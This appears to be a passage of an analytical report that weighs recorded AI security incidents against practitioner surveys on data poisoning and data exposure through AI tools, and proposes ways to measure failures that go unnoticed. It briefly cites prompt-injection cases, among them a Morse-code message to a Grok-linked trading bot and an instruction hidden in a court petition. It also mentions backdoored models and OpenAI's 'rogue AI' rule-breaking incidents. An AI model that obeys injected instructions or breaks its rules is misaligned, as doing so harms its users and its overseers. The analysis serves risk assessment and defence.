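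Incident 1471 could be classed as either false output or data exposure. An internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave bad advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The table lists the case under false output because the bad advice came first, while a breach report would list it as data exposure. Sorting incidents by harm would raise the number of data exposures from one to two.

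The 18 cases of false output partly reflect where people look for errors. Nine come from courts, where opposing lawyers and judges check citations and where rulings are usually public. Nobody routinely checks what an airline's chatbot tells customers, and few misled customers go to a tribunal as Moffatt did.

The larger collection, of 9,001 incidents, shows a similar pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues classified the incidents with a language model, which agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100. People misusing AI to harm others accounted for 43% of incidents, and failures and limitations of AI systems themselves for 13%. Security teams mostly worry about their own organisation's data and systems, so their rankings would differ from these records even if both were accurate.

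### Attacks in the wild and researchers' demonstrations

All three cases of untrusted data in the table appear to involve real outsiders. In the most expensive, from May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly sent the Morse code message to a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok. In another, somebody hid an instruction in a Brazilian labour-court petition, apparently to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In the third, Meta's support bot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. It is unclear from the title whether they deceived the bot or the bot skipped a check, so this case could also belong under rules not followed.

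These few cases show that prompt injection, which 11% of O'Reilly's respondents called a top concern, has already caused at least one financial loss outside the laboratory.

MITRE ATLAS is harder to use as evidence of real attacks because some of its case studies describe researchers' exercises. It now grades techniques by the evidence for them, and the grade "feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The growth from 33 to 57 case studies doesn't establish that attacks are increasing, especially since MITRE (2026) reports making case studies easier to submit.

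Articles about data poisoning often blur the same distinction between what attackers could do and what they have done. One by Professional Security has a section headed "Real-world impact", but its example is a study that simulated an attack on a medical dataset. The experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues also show only what an attacker could do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is still one of the few well-known cases outside a laboratory, and the users who corrupted it did little to hide what they were doing.

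Public evidence on compromised models is even scarcer. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) lists public model repositories among attackers' entry points, but that doesn't show how many models in those repositories are unsafe.

### The claim that 26% of organisations suffered data poisoning

IO (2025), a compliance software company, announced in September 2025 that 26% of the UK and US organisations it surveyed had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" in the past year. It described the attack as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems. If the figure is right, poisoning was more common among these organisations than ransomware (19%) and almost as common as phishing (30%).

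The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers (2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US) for IO from 23 July to 7 August 2025. It asked which types of security incident their business had experienced in the previous 12 months. About 780 chose AI data poisoning. Muncaster gives no definition of the term with the question, so respondents may have understood it differently.

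Few respondents could have known whether data poisoning had happened. An organisation that uses a supplier's model doesn't normally see the training data, and even developers who have the data can easily miss poisoned examples. Yet 86% of respondents felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning. Some may have found an intruder editing a database or a customer planting text in a document, which are real problems but not the kind IO's announcement describes.

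Other answers in the survey are also hard to believe. Only 20% of respondents said that no data had been compromised in the past year, which implies that about 80% had some compromised, but 31% reported a data breach. In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had received a fine for a breach or for violating data protection rules, and in the 2024 edition the share reporting no fine was 0%. Regulators in both countries fine a far smaller proportion of companies.

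Public records do not show anything close to 780 victims of data poisoning. None of the 122 incident titles describes poisoned training data, although many of the incidents date from 2024 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that people had previously thought of such attacks as more theoretical than widespread.

Companies keep many attacks quiet. *BlackFog Launches ADX Vision 2.0* (Robb, 2026) reports that one in nine ransomware attacks became public in early 2026. At that rate, the 780 IO respondents who reported poisoning would have produced about 87 public cases. Poisoning probably becomes public less often, because ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, while poisoners benefit from staying hidden. Even if only one case in 100 became public, there would be about eight. The most likely explanation is that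 most of the respondents meant something other than poisoning or were guessing. That makes the 26% figure unreliable, but it doesn't prove that poisoning is rare.

### The claim that 47% had data exposed through AI tools

In November 2026, the security company BlackFog published a more reliable figure, reporting that 47% of security leaders had experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools (McCague, 2026, *BlackFog Research*). The survey covered 400 IT security decision-makers at companies with more than 500 employees, half in the UK and half in the US (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

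These respondents had a better chance of noticing the problem than IO's respondents did, because data that leaves through an AI tool can show up in ordinary logs. Mitchell reports that 62% could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, but only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left. The other 52% would struggle to rule out an exposure, so the 47% figure may be an underestimate.

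The figure may also be too high, depending on what respondents counted as exposure. Among the affected organisations, 77% said that an approved tool was involved, or about 36% of everyone surveyed. If an airline clerk pastes a customer's name into an approved chatbot whose supplier deletes the text, some managers would call that exposure and others wouldn't. Digitalisation World's *AI data leaks impact 68% of organisations* reports a figure of 68% from a 2025 survey by the security company Metomic, also of about 400 security leaders in the two countries. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. Both companies sell products that stop data leaving an organisation, so both benefit from a broad definition of exposure.

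IBM's 20% is compatible with BlackFog's figure because it covers only unapproved AI use at organisations that had a breach. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) also suggests that the problem is common. It reports a 93% rise in employees attempting to upload sensitive data to AI tools, although software may have blocked some of those attempts.

BlackFog's figure is therefore a believable rough measure of how many large companies have had data put into an AI tool when it shouldn't have been. It doesn't measure how often anyone outside the company saw the data or was harmed as a result. Most of these events would never reach a public database, because no journalist would hear of them and the company would have little reason to publish them. So the single data exposure among the 122 titles is weak evidence against practitioners' most common worry.

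### Whether a low count means a rare threat

A low count can mean that a failure seldom happens, or that people seldom notice and report it. The number of cases on record depends on all three:

> expected recorded cases = N × d × r

N is the number of times the failure happened, d is the chance that somebody noticed, and r is the chance that a noticed case became public.

This limits what an empty record can rule out. If the expected number of recorded cases is 3 and cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is only about 5%. So when nobody has recorded a case, the number of attacks, N, is probably below 3/(d × r), where d is the share of attacks that victims notice and r is the share of noticed attacks that become public. If r is one in nine and victims notice half of all attacks, an empty record suggests fewer than 54 attacks. If they notice only 1%, that limit rises to 2,700.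 For poisoned training data, nobody knows which value of d is closer to the truth.

Researchers could find out by measuring detection directly, in a different way for each kind of failure:

| Failure | What would show whether it is rare or hidden |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | Record what staff send to AI tools at a random sample of companies, including some that report no exposure |
| Poisoned training data | Add harmless marked documents to a training set and count how many the developer's checks find |
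| Untrusted input | Search old emails and attachments for hidden instructions, then check what the agent did after reading them |
| Compromised model | Scan a random sample of public models, with some known backdoored ones mixed in |
| Harmful false output | Have staff check a random sample of the system's replies against the written rules |
| Rules not followed | Compare complete logs of an agent's actions with its rules, without relying on the agent's own account |

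If a developer's checks found most of the marked documents and no real poison, poisoning would probably be rare in that dataset. The absence of known attacks would be very weak evidence that poisoning is rare if the checks found none of the marked documents.

The résumé research that Loukides cites implies that attempted attacks through untrusted input are far more common than the incident databases suggest, but it doesn't establish how many succeeded.

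Incidents at AI companies suggest that rule-breaking can also go unnoticed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If a leading developer can take that long, an airline with a small security team could easily miss a few improper refunds. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes a framework that OpenAI introduced in September for reporting such incidents. If other developers introduce similar frameworks, recorded cases could rise even while their models get better at following rules.

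### When a rare failure deserves a high rank

An airline should rank risks by cost as well as frequency. Suppose it has a 47% chance each year of exposing data through an AI tool, at an average cost of $20,000, for an expected loss of $9,400 a year. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone exploits a backdoor in its refund agent and collects 10,000 refunds of $500 before anybody notices. That would cost $5 million, so the expected loss is $25,000 a year. The backdoor attack is 94 times less likely but should rank higher, especially if a $5 million loss could put the airline out of business.

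The 0.5% probability is the weakest part of this calculation because nobody can estimate it well from current records. At 0.05%, the expected loss would be only $2,500 and the ranking would reverse. The airline can't do much to improve the estimate, but it can reduce the damage. If a daily limit on refunds holds the total loss to $10,500, the expected loss from the backdoor falls to about $50 a year, even at 0.5%. The airline could then reasonably put data exposure first, as most practitioners do. However, the limit covers only payments, so a backdoor that made the agent reveal customers' medical notes could still deserve a high rank.
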